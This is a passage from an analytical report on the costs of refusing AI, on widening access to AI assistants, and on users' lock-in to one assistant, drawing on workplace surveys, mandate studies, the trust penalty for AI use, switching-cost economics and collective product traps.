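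On this view, Joan's problem is that the insurer has a capable assistant and she doesn't, not that she has to deal with AI. With an assistant of her own, she could find the relevant clause in her policy, draft her claim and learn how to appeal. A right to send a letter would leave her to do all of that alone.

The chapter treats access as more than owning a device or an account. People may have only a less capable assistant, or one that performs worse for people like them. They may also lack the knowledge to use it, which would matter a great deal if assistants came to control access to information and services. The chapter suggests that if governments and other organisations adopt assistants in areas that affect people's material well-being, people may no longer be able to opt out and still take a meaningful part in society.

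Its ideal is *liberatory access*. The term comes from the disability justice movement, where the writer Mia Mingus contrasted it with merely technical and logistical access. A ramp gets a wheelchair user into a meeting, but the others there may still ignore her. For assistants, the ideal is that people in different circumstances can participate fully and benefit fairly. Developers therefore have to consider access throughout design and deployment, not only when they set a price. The chapter warns that people in comfortable positions are often bad at foreseeing harm to others, which is a reason to involve those others early.

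Public programmes usually have more modest aims. The EU's Digital Decade programme aims for at least 80% of adults to have basic digital skills, all key public services to be online, and three-quarters of businesses to use cloud services, big data and AI by 2030. The University of Kentucky, which excused Durman, has its own programme to widen access to AI tools and improve AI literacy among students and staff. Mollman reports that by June 2026 its training hub had connected more than 2,000 employees with ways to learn about AI.

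An institution can both protect refusal and widen access, as Kentucky has. *The Right Not to Use the Internet and Protection against the Digital Divide* (2025) argues that a right not to go online could help fight digital inequality, because people who lack access or skills need offline services too. The two remedies conflict mostly over money and over what happens when one of them succeeds.

### What a human alternative costs

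A human alternative is useful only if people can bear to choose it. In the decision model, the user who found checking too burdensome averaged −10 by using the output unchecked. If the alternative involves a six-week wait that she values at −12, she will keep using the output unchecked. If the company shortens the queue so that she values the wait at −4, she will refuse the assistant and be 6 better off.

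Kużelewska, Tomaszuk and colleagues cite the view that offline teaching and health care are often better than the online versions. This difference in quality can create a different inequality, in which richer people pay for a doctor and poorer people make do with a chatbot.

People who refuse AI may also lose standing with those around them. *Navigating Religious AI Exemptions in the Workplace*, from the personnel software company BambooHR, reports that some human resources managers think exemptions from AI unfairly shift work to colleagues. Others saw no reason to penalise someone who can do the job without AI, unless AI is too deeply built into the job. By that standard, an employer could make exemptions harder to get by redesigning the work around AI.

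Someone also has to pay for the alternative. Suppose Joan's insurer could keep a team of human claims handlers for £300,000 a year. If 10,000 customers used the team, it would cost £30 per customer. If 9,000 of them moved to the assistant and the team stayed the same size, it would cost £300 for each customer who remained. The insurer would then be tempted to cut the team, which would lengthen the queue and drive more people away. A law like Wallonia's can prevent such cuts, but the public or the insurer's other customers must then cover the cost.

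### How access can harm people

By the same arithmetic, an access programme can hurt people who stay outside it. Each person it persuades to use the assistant gains whatever the assistant offers but makes the human service a little harder to justify. Kużelewska, Tomaszuk and colleagues report the observation that governments commonly respond to the side effects of digitalisation with more digitalisation. A right to use the internet can then become an obligation, because no effective offline alternative is left.

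People can also lose by being included. The development scholar Richard Heeks (2022) uses the term *adverse digital incorporation* for inclusion in a digital system that lets a more advantaged group extract disproportionate value from the work or resources of a less advantaged one. Heeks developed the concept for the global South because he thought research on the digital divide focused on people excluded from digital systems and neglected inequality among those included.

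Suppose the insurer gives Joan a free assistant to help with her claim. It is easy to use and nearly always accurate about her policy. But the insurer keeps her photographs and messages and uses them to train a system that finds reasons to refuse claims. Joan now has access to an assistant, but the insurer may benefit far more from the data she supplied. A literacy course might teach her to judge the assistant's accuracy without telling her how the insurer uses her data. Even if she knew, she might have to accept this use to get her claim paid.

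Liberatory access partly addresses this worry, since it requires the benefits to be fair. But it is much harder to measure than the number of people trained, and a programme that reports only how many employees took a course could count Joan as a success.

### Which decisions each remedy improves

The remedies help with different parts of the choice that a user faces.

| Decision | Protecting refusal | Widening access |
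|---|---|---|
| Whether to use AI at all | Lets people act on their doubts, if the alternative is good enough | Helps people who want AI but lack the means; can put pressure on the rest |
| Which assistant to use | Little direct effect | Helps if the programme offers a real choice of products |
| Which tasks to give it | Helps if people can refuse for some tasks only | Helps if training covers where the assistant fails |
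| Whether to accept an output | Helps if a person will properly review a disputed decision | Helps if training makes errors easier to find |

Protecting refusal mainly helps people decide whether to use AI at all. It lets them act on an accurate estimate of its reliability, but doesn't make their estimate more accurate. The overconfident colleague in the model expects 7.5 from unchecked use, so she would ignore a human alternative even if choosing it carried no penalty.

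Protecting refusal also makes people's behaviour more informative. Without the penalty for refusing, Ruth would use the assistant only if she thought it worth using, so her employer would learn something if she stopped. The vendor would also have to meet a higher standard of accuracy to keep its users, which would benefit even people who never refuse.

However, all-or-nothing exemptions are poorly suited to calibrating reliance by task. Ruth does not want to give up the assistant's help with cars. The law firm FordHarrison, in *Employers Should Prepare for Religious Objections to Workplace AI Use*, says that employers may find it easier to accommodate a narrow request, such as one covering only certain tools or tasks. An exemption limited to water claims would suit Ruth, but she has no religious objection to base it on.

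Access programmes do more to improve decisions about tasks and outputs, provided they teach people to find errors. If a course lowered the cost of a check from 15 to 5, a calibrated user for whom refusal was too costly would start checking and would average −2.2 instead of −10. But a course that oversold the assistant could, like an official label, lead her not to check at all. Organisers who measure a programme's success by adoption have little reason to look for this difference.

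Widening access may also determine which assistant people use. Mollman reports that Kentucky has standardised on a group of products that includes three of Microsoft's Copilot assistants. Training built around those assistants would not necessarily help staff judge whether another company's product would serve them better.

Joan's right to contest a refusal applies to a single output, and it solves a problem that training Ruth would not. A wrongful refusal harms Ruth little, but Joan bears much of the loss and knows what happened in her kitchen. If she can make someone read the file, the person with the most to lose decides whether the refusal gets checked. This works only for errors that hurt customers, since nobody appeals against a payment they should not have received, and only if those customers suspect a mistake.

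## How much refusing AI costs people now

Protecting refusal and widening access both cost money, and the case for either depends on how much people lose by refusing AI. This loss is *C* in the decision model, and the examples used invented values for it. The actual loss varies widely. Some employers now require AI use, and a few have dismissed people who refused, but about half of US workers keep their jobs while hardly using AI. The evidence is strongest for office work, where software records who uses AI, and much more limited for services.

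### Layoffs among workers who rarely use AI

The polling company Gallup has found a link between using AI and keeping a job. In *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*, James and Pendell report that 62% of laid-off workers used AI once a year or less, compared with 50% of people with jobs. By those figures, the odds of being in the laid-off group were about 1.6 times as high for these non-users as for people who used AI more often.

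The gap was much wider in the technology industry. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Workers Who Rarely Use AI Face Triple the Layoff Risk* (2026) puts the predicted probability of having lost a job in a layoff at about 18% for tech workers who used AI less than monthly and 6% for those who used it at least monthly. The data come from Gallup's February 2026 survey of more than 23,000 US workers, including 660 who were out of work.

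This correlation could arise without any employer punishing refusal. Gallup measured how often people used AI, not whether they had refused it, so its non-users include people whose jobs gave them no occasion to use it. A software company might also close a support team that had never received AI tools while keeping the engineers who had. Gallup adjusted the overall comparison for age, education, type of industry and time since the layoff. The last adjustment matters because people laid off two years ago left when fewer workers used AI. But James and Pendell accept that skills, type of role or something unmeasured may explain the gap.

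The survey also missed people who had already found a new job, because it covered only those who were out of work when Gallup asked. If employers laid off users and non-users at the same rate, but non-users took 1.6 times as long to find work, the survey would find about the same excess of non-users. Not using AI would still hurt workers in that case, but through hiring rather than layoffs.

The tech figures are based on few people. About 13% of the laid-off workers, at most 86 of the 660, came from the technology industry, and Gallup then divided them by how often they used AI. The true difference could easily be somewhat larger or smaller than threefold.

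Even a partly causal link would matter. If rarely using AI caused a quarter of the 12-point difference, it would raise a tech worker's risk of layoff by 3 percentage points. For someone who would lose £20,000 in a layoff, the expected cost would be £600.

Gallup also asked laid-off workers to say in their own words why they had lost their jobs, and 1% named AI or automation as the main cause. This figure mostly concerns the worry that AI will replace people. It is weak evidence about refusal, because an employer may call a decision restructuring whatever the real reason, and someone fired for refusing to use AI might not call it a layoff. It does suggest that few laid-off Americans believe they lost their jobs because of AI.

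The most direct evidence that workers are not generally compelled to use AI is that 50% of employed workers were non-users. They had kept their jobs more than three years after ChatGPT came out, so for a large part of the American workforce the disadvantage of not using AI has so far been small or has yet to appear. Gallup, which sells advice to employers on AI adoption, nevertheless emphasises the risk these workers run.

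### Quotas for AI use

Employers that require AI tend to measure its use. In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that some workplaces hold compulsory training, while others make staff spend a certain amount of time on AI platforms or use a set number of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) quotes the Post article at length. In the article, Arvind Karunakaran, who studies management at Stanford University, says that mandates may raise productivity at first, but that employees later tend to feel devalued and look for ways to meet the requirement superficially.

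Informal pressure can have a similar effect. *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) reports that workers feel they have to use AI even when it slows them down, and that some lie about how much it has helped. An employer who believed these workers would overestimate both the tool's usefulness and their opinion of it.

The best-measured mandate is from a large medical-device company in China. For *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) had access to the text and time of every query staff sent to the company's internal AI assistant. The company opened the assistant to staff in March 2025, and only 14.8% of them tried it in the first month. It then required all of its roughly 5,000 non-production employees to submit at least 200 queries a month. Employees who fell short received a formal warning the first time and faced a fine of 200 yuan, about 2%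 of average monthly pay, if they did so repeatedly. If Ruth earned £2,500 a month, her £100 bonus would be 4% of her monthly pay, twice the share taken by the fine.

The rule did not apply to the company's production workers, who made up over 40% of its workforce of about 9,000.

The mandate brought in many new users, with 31.2% of employees trying the assistant for the first time in April and another 9.1% in May. Including early adopters, about 55% of employees had used it, so about 45% had apparently still not sent a single query two months after the mandate. Most users aimed for the target. Among them, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220. Activity jumped near the end of the month.

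Gong and colleagues classed 31% of the queries as low quality because they either exactly repeated one of the employee's earlier queries that month or were personal or off-task. The repeats clustered near the deadline, which suggests that some were meant to fill the quota, though people also sometimes repeat a question in the hope of a better answer. The true share of padding may be higher than 31%, since an employee could also fill the quota with pointless questions about work.

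In July 2025 headquarters cut the target from 200 to 100 after branches complained that meeting it took too long. Some branches treated the memo announcing the change as binding and others as a guideline, so 19 switched immediately while 15 enforced the old target until the end of the year. Gong and colleagues compared employees under the two targets in the same months. The lower target reduced usage by 29 queries a month, or 30%, and repeated or off-task queries accounted for about 90% of the drop. The number of useful queries barely changed. Monthly sales rose by 7% among more than 500 sales staff.

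The comparison is fairly convincing because, although branches did not switch at random, sales in the switching branches had previously followed the same trend as elsewhere. But it only compares a quota of 200 with a quota of 100. The study cannot establish whether the company would have done better without a mandate, because the original order applied to everyone at once and left no similar group without one.

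The padding affects estimates of *C* because people who can fake their use of AI can avoid the full penalty for refusing it. Their *C* is the penalty or the burden of faking, whichever is less. If a junk query takes 20 seconds, 200 a month take about 67 minutes. An employee who valued that time at less than the fine would send the queries and then do the job as before, without relying on the answers.

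A mandate to use AI is harder to evade when it is built into the work than when the employer counts queries. Ruth's company counts claims, and each claim needs a decision, so she cannot meet the mandate by typing nonsense into a chat window.

### Dismissals

Some chief executives have described firing people for not adopting AI tools. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, bought every engineer licences for two AI coding tools. Managers expected sign-up to take months, but Armstrong told engineers to sign up by the end of the week or come to a meeting on Saturday to explain why they hadn't. He later recalled that some of those who came had a good reason, such as having just returned from a trip, and that those who didn't were fired (Fortune, 2025).

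These engineers lost their jobs for failing to open an account, not for doubting the tools' output. Armstrong had said that they did not yet have to use the tools every day, so an engineer could have signed up on the Friday and gone on writing code by hand. The dismissals are therefore evidence that visible refusal can be punished very severely, but they offer little evidence about what happens to people who rely on AI sparingly. Fortune (2026) recounts the firings in its coverage of Coinbase's May 2026 layoffs, which cut 14% of staff. But Armstrong also talked then about removing layers of management, so the people who left in that round can't be assumed to have refused AI.

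Eric Vaughan, who runs the business software company IgniteTech, claims to have gone much further. In *This tech CEO fired 80% of his workforce over AI resistance* (Stoller, 2026), he says he let go about four-fifths of his staff for refusing to take up AI, even after a year of training. For one quarter, the company had given staff one day a week to learn it. Vaughan said that if he did it again, he would start by replacing people.

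This is the employer's account, and the employees might have described their objections differently. Refusing to take up AI could mean anything from never logging in to complaining that a tool made mistakes. The difference matters for calibration because someone who tests an assistant, finds it unreliable and limits its use accordingly is doing what advocates of calibrated reliance recommend. A manager who wants enthusiasm may see this only as resistance.

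*Remote Employee Fired After Refusing To Be Photographed by an AI Tool* (Tech Times UK, 2026) describes a New Jersey lawsuit in which Glennis Von Sander-Timinski alleges that Sutherland Healthcare Solutions dismissed her after she objected to software that photographed her through her webcam about 160 times a day. Her doctor had cited anxiety and flare-ups of lupus. These are only allegations, and the software watched her instead of advising her, so she had no output to rely on or reject. Her case is closer to Joan's than to Ruth's, because Joan also objects to what AI does to her.

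Religious exemptions like the one Osmonbekov describes in Kentucky can protect a few workers from this risk, but these cases don't show how common the risk is. Executives who fire people over AI and talk about it on podcasts and at conferences are probably not typical employers.

### The penalty for using AI

Workers can also lose by using AI. Samuel Meyers and Yochanan Bigman of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, with Roman Briker of the German business school WHU, published six studies of this in *The Leadership Quarterly* in 2026. The studies measured something narrower than the finding often reported in the press, that managers trust 68% of employees who work without AI and 24% of those who use it.

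According to *Six studies reveal the trust penalty of using AI on the job* (Dolan, 2026), workers in a pilot each wrote a social media post and reported how many minutes it took. Detection software then classed each post as the worker's own, written by a language model, or plagiarized. In the first study, 392 full-time managers each learned how the software had classed a worker's post, but never saw the post itself. They had to choose between relying on the worker's reported time and paying to check it.

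- A manager who relied on an honest report earned $1.50.
- A manager who relied on an exaggerated report earned nothing.
- A manager who checked earned $1.00.

The predicted probability that a manager would rely on the report was 68% if the worker had written the post, 24% if a language model had, and 11% if the worker had copied it from someone else.

If a manager believes the report is honest with probability *q*, relying earns 1.50*q* on average and checking earns 1.00, so a manager who cares only about the bonus should rely when *q* is above two-thirds. Such a manager would switch from relying to checking if their estimate fell from 70% to 60%. A modest loss of confidence could therefore produce the drop from 68% to 24% if many managers started near the threshold, so the drop does not mean that managers thought AI users were about a third as honest as the others.

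The question about time also gives managers a particular reason to suspect AI users, who had more room to exaggerate how long they worked because a language model can produce a post in seconds. But the managers also gave AI users lower scores on ordinary survey measures of trust, and the penalty remained after the researchers accounted for how competent and professional the managers thought they were.

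Avi Blizovsky (2026), writing on the Israeli science site Hayadan, adds that five of the six studies were games with real money and the sixth was a field study of academics assessing work by their own graduate students. The penalty appeared even where the organisation permitted AI, and Dolan reports that it held for managers who used AI themselves and however important the task was. Only an explicit policy of encouraging AI reduced the penalty below statistical significance. Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*, writes that the penalty also applies where employers actively encourage AI, but both more detailed accounts contradict this.

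A field experiment on the freelance platform Upwork found that workers expect such a penalty and act on it. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 people to categorise images with the help of AI recommendations. Each knew that a personnel specialist would assess them and 30% would get a second job at double the pay. Some learned that the specialist would see only their accuracy, and others that the specialist would also see how often they had changed an answer to match the AI's.

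Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when their reliance was private and 26.2% when it was visible. Their accuracy on the images was 79.1% and 76.4%, respectively. When their reliance was visible, they also spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. Telling workers that the specialist knew of their strong record on the platform did not help either.

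Their fear had some basis. Almog later had workers rate one another, with pay that depended only on their eventual partner's accuracy. The workers marked people down slightly more for accepting three extra AI recommendations than for giving one wrong answer.

Hiding one's use of AI is risky. A University of Arizona article describes research in which people who disclosed using AI lost some of others' trust, and those whose use came out later lost more. Some managers have begun to forbid uses of AI that others demand. Tangermann mentions the head of a recruiting company who banned AI-written messages between colleagues, and another chief executive who threatened to fire the next person to send one unedited.

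These penalties reduce the net cost of refusing. If using the assistant also lowers her manager's opinion of Ruth, a loss she values at *U*, she will use it only if *V* + *E* − *U* > 0, rather than *V* + *E* > 0. With the same £40 of extra work and £100 bonus, she would stop using it once *U* rose above £60 a month.

*E* and *U* probably tend to fall on different people. A company that pays a bonus for using AI is encouraging it, so Ruth's manager is unlikely to think less of her for complying. The penalty for use should be greatest where an employer has allowed AI without recommending it, and the pressure to use AI is likely to be weaker there. Workers may face both if their company has a quota but their own manager despises AI-written work.

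### Services that replace people with AI

Customers who refuse to use AI may find that no person is available to help them. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in early 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, which it said was equivalent to the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and that customers should always be able to reach a person. Later that year, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice system, then reversed the decision when the staff union challenged it.

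Both companies had commercial reasons to keep human staff on the phones, since dissatisfied customers can switch to a competitor, but someone applying for a state benefit has no other provider to turn to. Neither reversal shows what happened to customers who had declined the AI before the companies changed course, and the companies had little reason to find out. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned in 2023 that people who need help from their bank can get stuck in a loop with a chatbot that offers no way to reach a person.

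The cost of refusing an AI assistant depends mainly on whether there is another way to get the same service. If Joan could reach a claims handler after 40 minutes on hold, and valued her time at £15 an hour, refusing the insurer's assistant would cost her £10. If there were no claims handler and her kitchen needed £6,000 of repairs, refusing could cost her up to £6,000. An average over all the insurer's customers would hide this difference, because most of them never object to the form.

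Many people cannot use a digital channel even if they want to. The International Telecommunication Union estimated that 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025. Eurostat found that about 56% of people aged 16 to 74 in the European Union had at least basic digital skills in 2023, well short of the 80% target for 2030. These figures measure access and ability rather than objections to AI, but they are relevant because when a service replaces its counter staff with a chatbot, people who can't use the chatbot lose the same help as people who refuse to use it.

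### An analogy from food rations in India

An older technology, fingerprint identification, provides a much better measure of how compulsion affects people who cannot comply. India sells subsidised food to poor households through ration shops. In the state of Jharkhand, the government began requiring a household member to prove their identity at the shop with a fingerprint, which a device checked against Aadhaar, the national identity database. Officials wanted to stop dealers from recording fake sales and selling the grain elsewhere.

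The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar worked with the government to introduce the requirement in a random order across areas with about 15 million beneficiaries, and reported the results in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020). Because the order was random, a difference between early and late areas is good evidence of the requirement's effect.

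On its own, the requirement did not reduce the diversion of food, and it made collecting rations slightly more costly for the average household. But households that had not previously registered an Aadhaar number for their rations received 10% less. When the government later used the transaction records to decide how much grain to send each shop, diversion and the amount that genuine beneficiaries received both fell a great deal.

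The loss was easy to miss because it fell on a minority. If a quarter of households lose 10% of their rations and the rest lose nothing, the average loss is 2.5%, which an official might reasonably accept in return for less corruption.

The fingerprint reader is comparable to an AI assistant as a condition of access, since people might similarly have to go through a chatbot to get something they are entitled to. Unlike an assistant, the reader gives no advice, so nobody had to decide whether to believe it. As far as the study can establish, most of the households that lost food had not refused anything. The comparison suggests that anyone measuring the cost of an AI-only channel should look separately at the people least able to use it, before closing the alternative. It gives no reason to expect a loss of 10% in particular.

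### The costs compared

The table includes the penalties for using AI, since they offset the cost of refusing it.

| Setting | Who imposes the cost | Size | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US workers in general | Employers, if the link is causal | Non-users are 62% of the laid-off and 50% of the employed | Large survey, but a correlation |
| US tech workers who use AI less than monthly | Employers, if the link is causal | Predicted layoff probability of 18%, against 6% for regular users | Same survey, with few laid-off tech workers |
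| Office staff at a Chinese medical-device company | Employer | A warning, then a fine of about 2% of monthly pay; staff could avoid it with junk queries | Strong: complete query logs |
| Coinbase and IgniteTech | Chief executives | Loss of the job | Weak: mainly the executives' own accounts |
| Workers whose managers learn that they used AI | Managers | Probability of relying on their reported time falls from 68% to 24% | Good experiments, but small sums and a narrow measure |
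| Freelancers whose use of AI is visible | Evaluators, and workers' fear of them | Accuracy falls from 79.1% to 76.4% | Strong: randomised field experiment |
| Customers of firms that replace staff with AI | Firms | From a wait on the phone to loss of the service | Weak: company statements and a regulator's warning |
| Food rations in Jharkhand (analogy, not AI) | State government | 10% less food for households without a registered identity number | Strong: very large randomised study |

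## Whether users are locked in to one assistant or to AI as such

The penalties for refusing AI mostly fall on people who use no assistant, so users who switch to another company's product would usually still avoid them. Such penalties can therefore lock people in to AI as a whole, rather than to a single provider as switching costs do.

A person can be locked in to one assistant, to AI as such, or to both. Suppose Sam is a freelance claims adjuster who pays for his own assistant. He could move to a rival in an afternoon, but insurers only hire adjusters who return reports the same day, and he can't do that without AI. His retired neighbour has told a chatbot about every plant in her garden and would hate to start again with another, but she could go back to her gardening books tomorrow. A law that let users take their records to a rival would help the neighbour but not Sam, who would gain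 more if insurers allowed more time for reports.

### How switching costs keep users

*Competition When Consumers Have Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 1995) helped establish that the cost of changing supplier weakens competition and protects established firms. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) traces this cost to a buyer's wish for his own purchases to be compatible with one another. For example, a user may want next month's assistant to know what he told it this month, which is easiest if he stays with the same company.

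Suppose a rival assistant would be better for him by *b* a month, moving would cost him *S* once, and he looks *H* months ahead. He gains by moving if

*bH* > *S*.

If the rival assistant is worth 5 a month more to Sam and switching loses him 40, he breaks even after eight months. He will leave only if he looks further ahead than that.

| Switching cost | Months he looks ahead | Gain from a rival better by 5 a month | What he does | Monthly decline his provider can get away with |
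|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6 | 30 | Stays | 6.67 |
| 40 | 12 | 60 | Leaves | 3.33 |
| 15 | 6 | 30 | Leaves | 2.50 |
| 15 | 12 | 60 | Leaves | 1.25 |

The last column assumes the two assistants start out equally good. Sam's provider can then worsen its service, or raise its price, by up to *S*/*H* a month before he would gain by leaving.

Even the largest of these declines is small compared with the loss from one error. In the decision model, a right output gained the user 10 and a wrong one lost 40, so each extra error leaves the user 50 worse off. If Sam accepts output unchecked, a decline of 6.67 a month amounts to one more error every seven and a half months, which he would probably never notice. He might miss a much larger decline too, and a user who doesn't know that his assistant has got worse has no reason to switch, even if the switching cost is small. Competition on accuracy therefore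 depends on whether users, or someone acting for them, can tell how accurate each assistant is.

Switching costs do not always leave customers worse off. A provider that expects to charge Sam an extra 40 once he has settled in can give him 40 off at the start, and competition for new customers may force it to. Farrell and Klemperer call this "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing. They accept that it does no harm in the simplest models, but argue that in practice it often gives customers the wrong signals about whether to switch. Sam can learn little from a cheap first year about whether the assistant will be worth its later price. They think switching costs are more likely to raise prices than to lower them.

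Switching costs also make it hard for a new company to win users who already have an assistant. But they can help a small newcomer attract people choosing their first, because an established firm that has to charge everyone the same price may prefer to keep it high to earn more from its existing customers.

### How many assistants people rely on

Most users have tried more than one assistant, but fewer than half seem to depend on more than one. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, by Zou (2026) of the company Profound, reports on a June 2026 survey of 1,999 American adults who had used an AI assistant in the past month. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% used different assistants for different tasks.

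Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) found in *Beyond Benchmarks* that 82.4% of 170 active users had used at least two platforms in the previous six months, and 52.9% had used at least three. They recruited people in late 2025 through professional networks and online communities, mainly on Reddit, so their sample leans towards technology workers and heavy users. They conclude that switching costs are negligible, since anyone can open a different browser tab.

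The two surveys' results are more similar than they appear. Awan et al.'s respondents had used an average of 2.83 platforms. Zou's respondents had used an average of about 2.9 of eight platforms in the past month, based on adding up the shares who had used each one. But Zou also asked which platform people mainly used for each of six kinds of task, such as coding, creative work and personal advice. They named an average of only about 1.4 to 1.6 different platforms across the six, depending on age.

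Users can try a second assistant without coming to rely on it, because opening an account is much easier than moving their work. Sam might ask a second assistant about the cricket once a week while keeping all his clients' files with the first. Having tried the second still makes him a little freer, because he already knows how it works and has an alternative if the first disappoints him.

The 43% figure is also an imperfect measure of how free users are to choose an assistant. Zou counted people as using several assistants if they named at least two different platforms as their main ones for different tasks. That includes people who use ChatGPT at home and Microsoft's Copilot at work because their employer supplies it. Only 28% of people on paid Copilot plans had bought the plan themselves. The measure leaves out anyone who asks two assistants the same question and compares the answers,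 which is a useful way to check them.

Using one assistant for everything does not prove that a person is locked in. In Zou's data, people who mainly used Google's Gemini were the least likely to spread their tasks over several platforms, at 38%, compared with 51% of those who mainly used Anthropic's Claude. Yet the Gemini users also reported the lowest switching costs. They may be content with it, or not care enough to look for alternatives.

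Some users seem to match assistants to tasks. Claude was the main assistant for 7% of Zou's respondents, but for 33% of those who used AI for coding. If the coders chose Claude because it made fewer mistakes for them, they were calibrating by task when they chose a provider. People who have never used an assistant may find it hard to judge how often it would make mistakes for them. Of those who had heard of Claude but did not use it, 41% ranked it among their three most trusted platforms, compared with 76% of its users. Using Claude may have raised users' trust, but people who already trusted it may also have been more likely to start using it, and Zou's survey cannot separate the two effects.

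What users do when a service gets worse or more expensive would be better evidence of lock-in. Awan and colleagues asked 69 people who paid for ChatGPT how they would respond to a 25% price rise, or an extra 5 a month on a plan costing 20.

- 43.5% would keep their plan.
- 21.7% would move to a cheaper one.
- 20.3% would switch to a competitor.
- 14.5% would stop using AI tools entirely.

About a third of the respondents, 24 people, said they would leave the provider, and 10 of those 24 said they would also stop using AI altogether. The question was hypothetical, the respondents were a small group of enthusiasts, and people often stay after saying they will leave. Still, some paying customers evidently do not feel locked in to AI.

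### Stored memory and the right to move it

An assistant that remembers its user is more useful and harder to leave. Suppose 25 of Sam's switching cost of 40 comes from having to explain his clients, templates and preferences to a new assistant, and the other 15 from learning how the new one works. If he could transfer that information, his switching cost would fall to 15, and he would leave for the better rival even if he looked only six months ahead. If he can't, that 25 will probably grow the longer he stays.

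Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, argue that stored memory also gives the provider power over the user. The company can search and combine years of conversations that the user has mostly forgotten. In one of their examples, a customer disputes a decision such as a refused loan, and the company cites old conversations that the customer has no comparable record of. Dorri and Zwick expect this imbalance to matter most in long relationships with high stakes, and less where users can see and delete what the company has stored. Their argument is conceptual and doesn't measure how many people stay with an assistant because of its memory.

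Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries*, are more optimistic. They point out that people can already download their records from many services but can do little with gigabytes of files in different formats, whereas AI agents can read those files as they are. In a small test, 15 people downloaded their own records and had an agent predict their Amazon purchases. At least one of the agent's top five guesses was right in 86.6% of cases when it could read only their Amazon history, and in 90.0% when it could also read their Google and YouTube activity.

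The test suggests that mismatched formats need not stop people from moving their data. It is weak evidence about changing assistants, because the agent was predicting purchases and recommending videos, not taking over another assistant's work. An agent that had read all of someone's records might also become the hardest service to leave. Wang and his co-authors recognise that an AI provider could have a more complete picture of a person than any platform has now. They expect this to be temporary, because people will increasingly be able to run capable models on their own devices.

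If Sam lived in the EU, Article 20 of the GDPR would let him get a machine-readable copy of the personal data he has provided to a company and pass it to another company. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, adds rights over data from connected devices. Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta and X all offer tools for downloading personal data, which people can use without citing any law.

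Article 20 clearly covers the messages Sam typed, but it may not cover the conclusions the assistant drew from them, such as a note that one client always disputes depreciation. Those conclusions may be the most useful part of its memory. Sam could ask the old assistant to write out what it has stored about him, and he could give that to the new one, but he couldn't easily tell what was missing.

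In *Data Portability Revisited*, Fenwick, Fertik and colleagues (2025) argue that EU portability law still serves the companies that hold data more than the people the data describes. They want individuals to keep their data in a secure space of their own and let AI applications use it there. Their review covers the law only up to September 2024, before the Data Act applied, but that Act's rules on connected devices do little for someone whose records are conversations.

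Sam cannot transfer what he has learned about his assistant's mistakes by exporting his data. If he knows that it often misreads depreciation tables, he can check those and accept most of the rest. A rival may read the tables perfectly but make errors elsewhere, so he would have to learn again where to check. Good calibration is therefore partly specific to one product, and a careful user may lose more by switching than a careless one. Published error rates for each kind of task would make switching easier, as would a trial period in which he ran both assistants on the same files.

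Memory probably makes it harder to leave an assistant, and export tools can probably remove some of that difficulty. These studies don't measure the size of either effect, but the surveys suggest that users are far from fully locked in to a single assistant.

### Network effects and the collective trap

Other people's choices can also keep someone using a product through network effects. A telephone network, for example, becomes more useful with each new subscriber. Assistants probably have weaker network effects. Sam's reports don't improve when other adjusters use the same assistant, although he might benefit if its popularity led software companies to connect their products to it.

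If Sam used no assistant, he could still lose work to adjusters who used one, whichever one it was. Suppose he and nine others compete for a fixed amount of work. If all ten use AI, each gets the same share of the work as if nobody did, but is 10 a month worse off because of subscription fees and tedious checking. If Sam alone gives it up, he loses work worth 25 a month to his faster rivals.

Sam therefore keeps using the assistant, because −10 is better than −25. People usually value an assistant by how much worse off the user would be if he alone gave it up, which for Sam gives +15 a month. But compared with a world in which no adjuster had an assistant, it is worth −10 to him, so he would happily give it up if the others did too.

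Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, call this a product market trap and compare it to a prisoner's dilemma. Let *X* be the share of other people who use a product, *u*(1, *X*) a person's benefit from using it after paying for it, and *u*(0, *X*) their benefit from not using it. Both are measured against a world where nobody has the product. The person is in a trap if

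*u*(0, *X*) < *u*(1, *X*) < 0.

Most earlier economic models assumed that *u*(0, *X*) is always zero, meaning that people who don't use a product are unaffected by those who do. If it is negative and falls as *X* rises, being excluded harms non-users more as the product becomes more popular. UNSW (2026), the Australian university, reports a comparison of such products to parties that people would rather skip but feel they must attend because others are going.

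This trap differs from the older worry that a whole market may get stuck with an inferior product because nobody wants to switch alone. In that case, everyone could solve the problem by switching to a better rival together, whereas people in this trap would prefer that no such product existed. The trap can also be limited to one group. If Sam and his competitors produce faster reports, insurers and their customers may benefit even though the adjusters wish none of them had an assistant.

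### The experiment with TikTok and Instagram

Bursztyn and his co-authors tested the idea on more than 1,000 American college students in 2023. They asked students how much they would want to be paid to switch off TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, or how much they would pay to have it switched off. The students knew that a randomly drawn offer could make their answers binding, so they had a reason to answer honestly.

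*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports average results for platform users from a study that varied what would happen to everyone else's accounts. The researchers told students that the joint shutdown of accounts would go ahead only if two-thirds of the students at their university could be recruited.

| Accounts switched off for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
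|---|---|---|
| The student's own, while others carry on | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The student's own, after the researchers have asked all other participants to switch off theirs for money | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| Those of all participants at the university, including the student's | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

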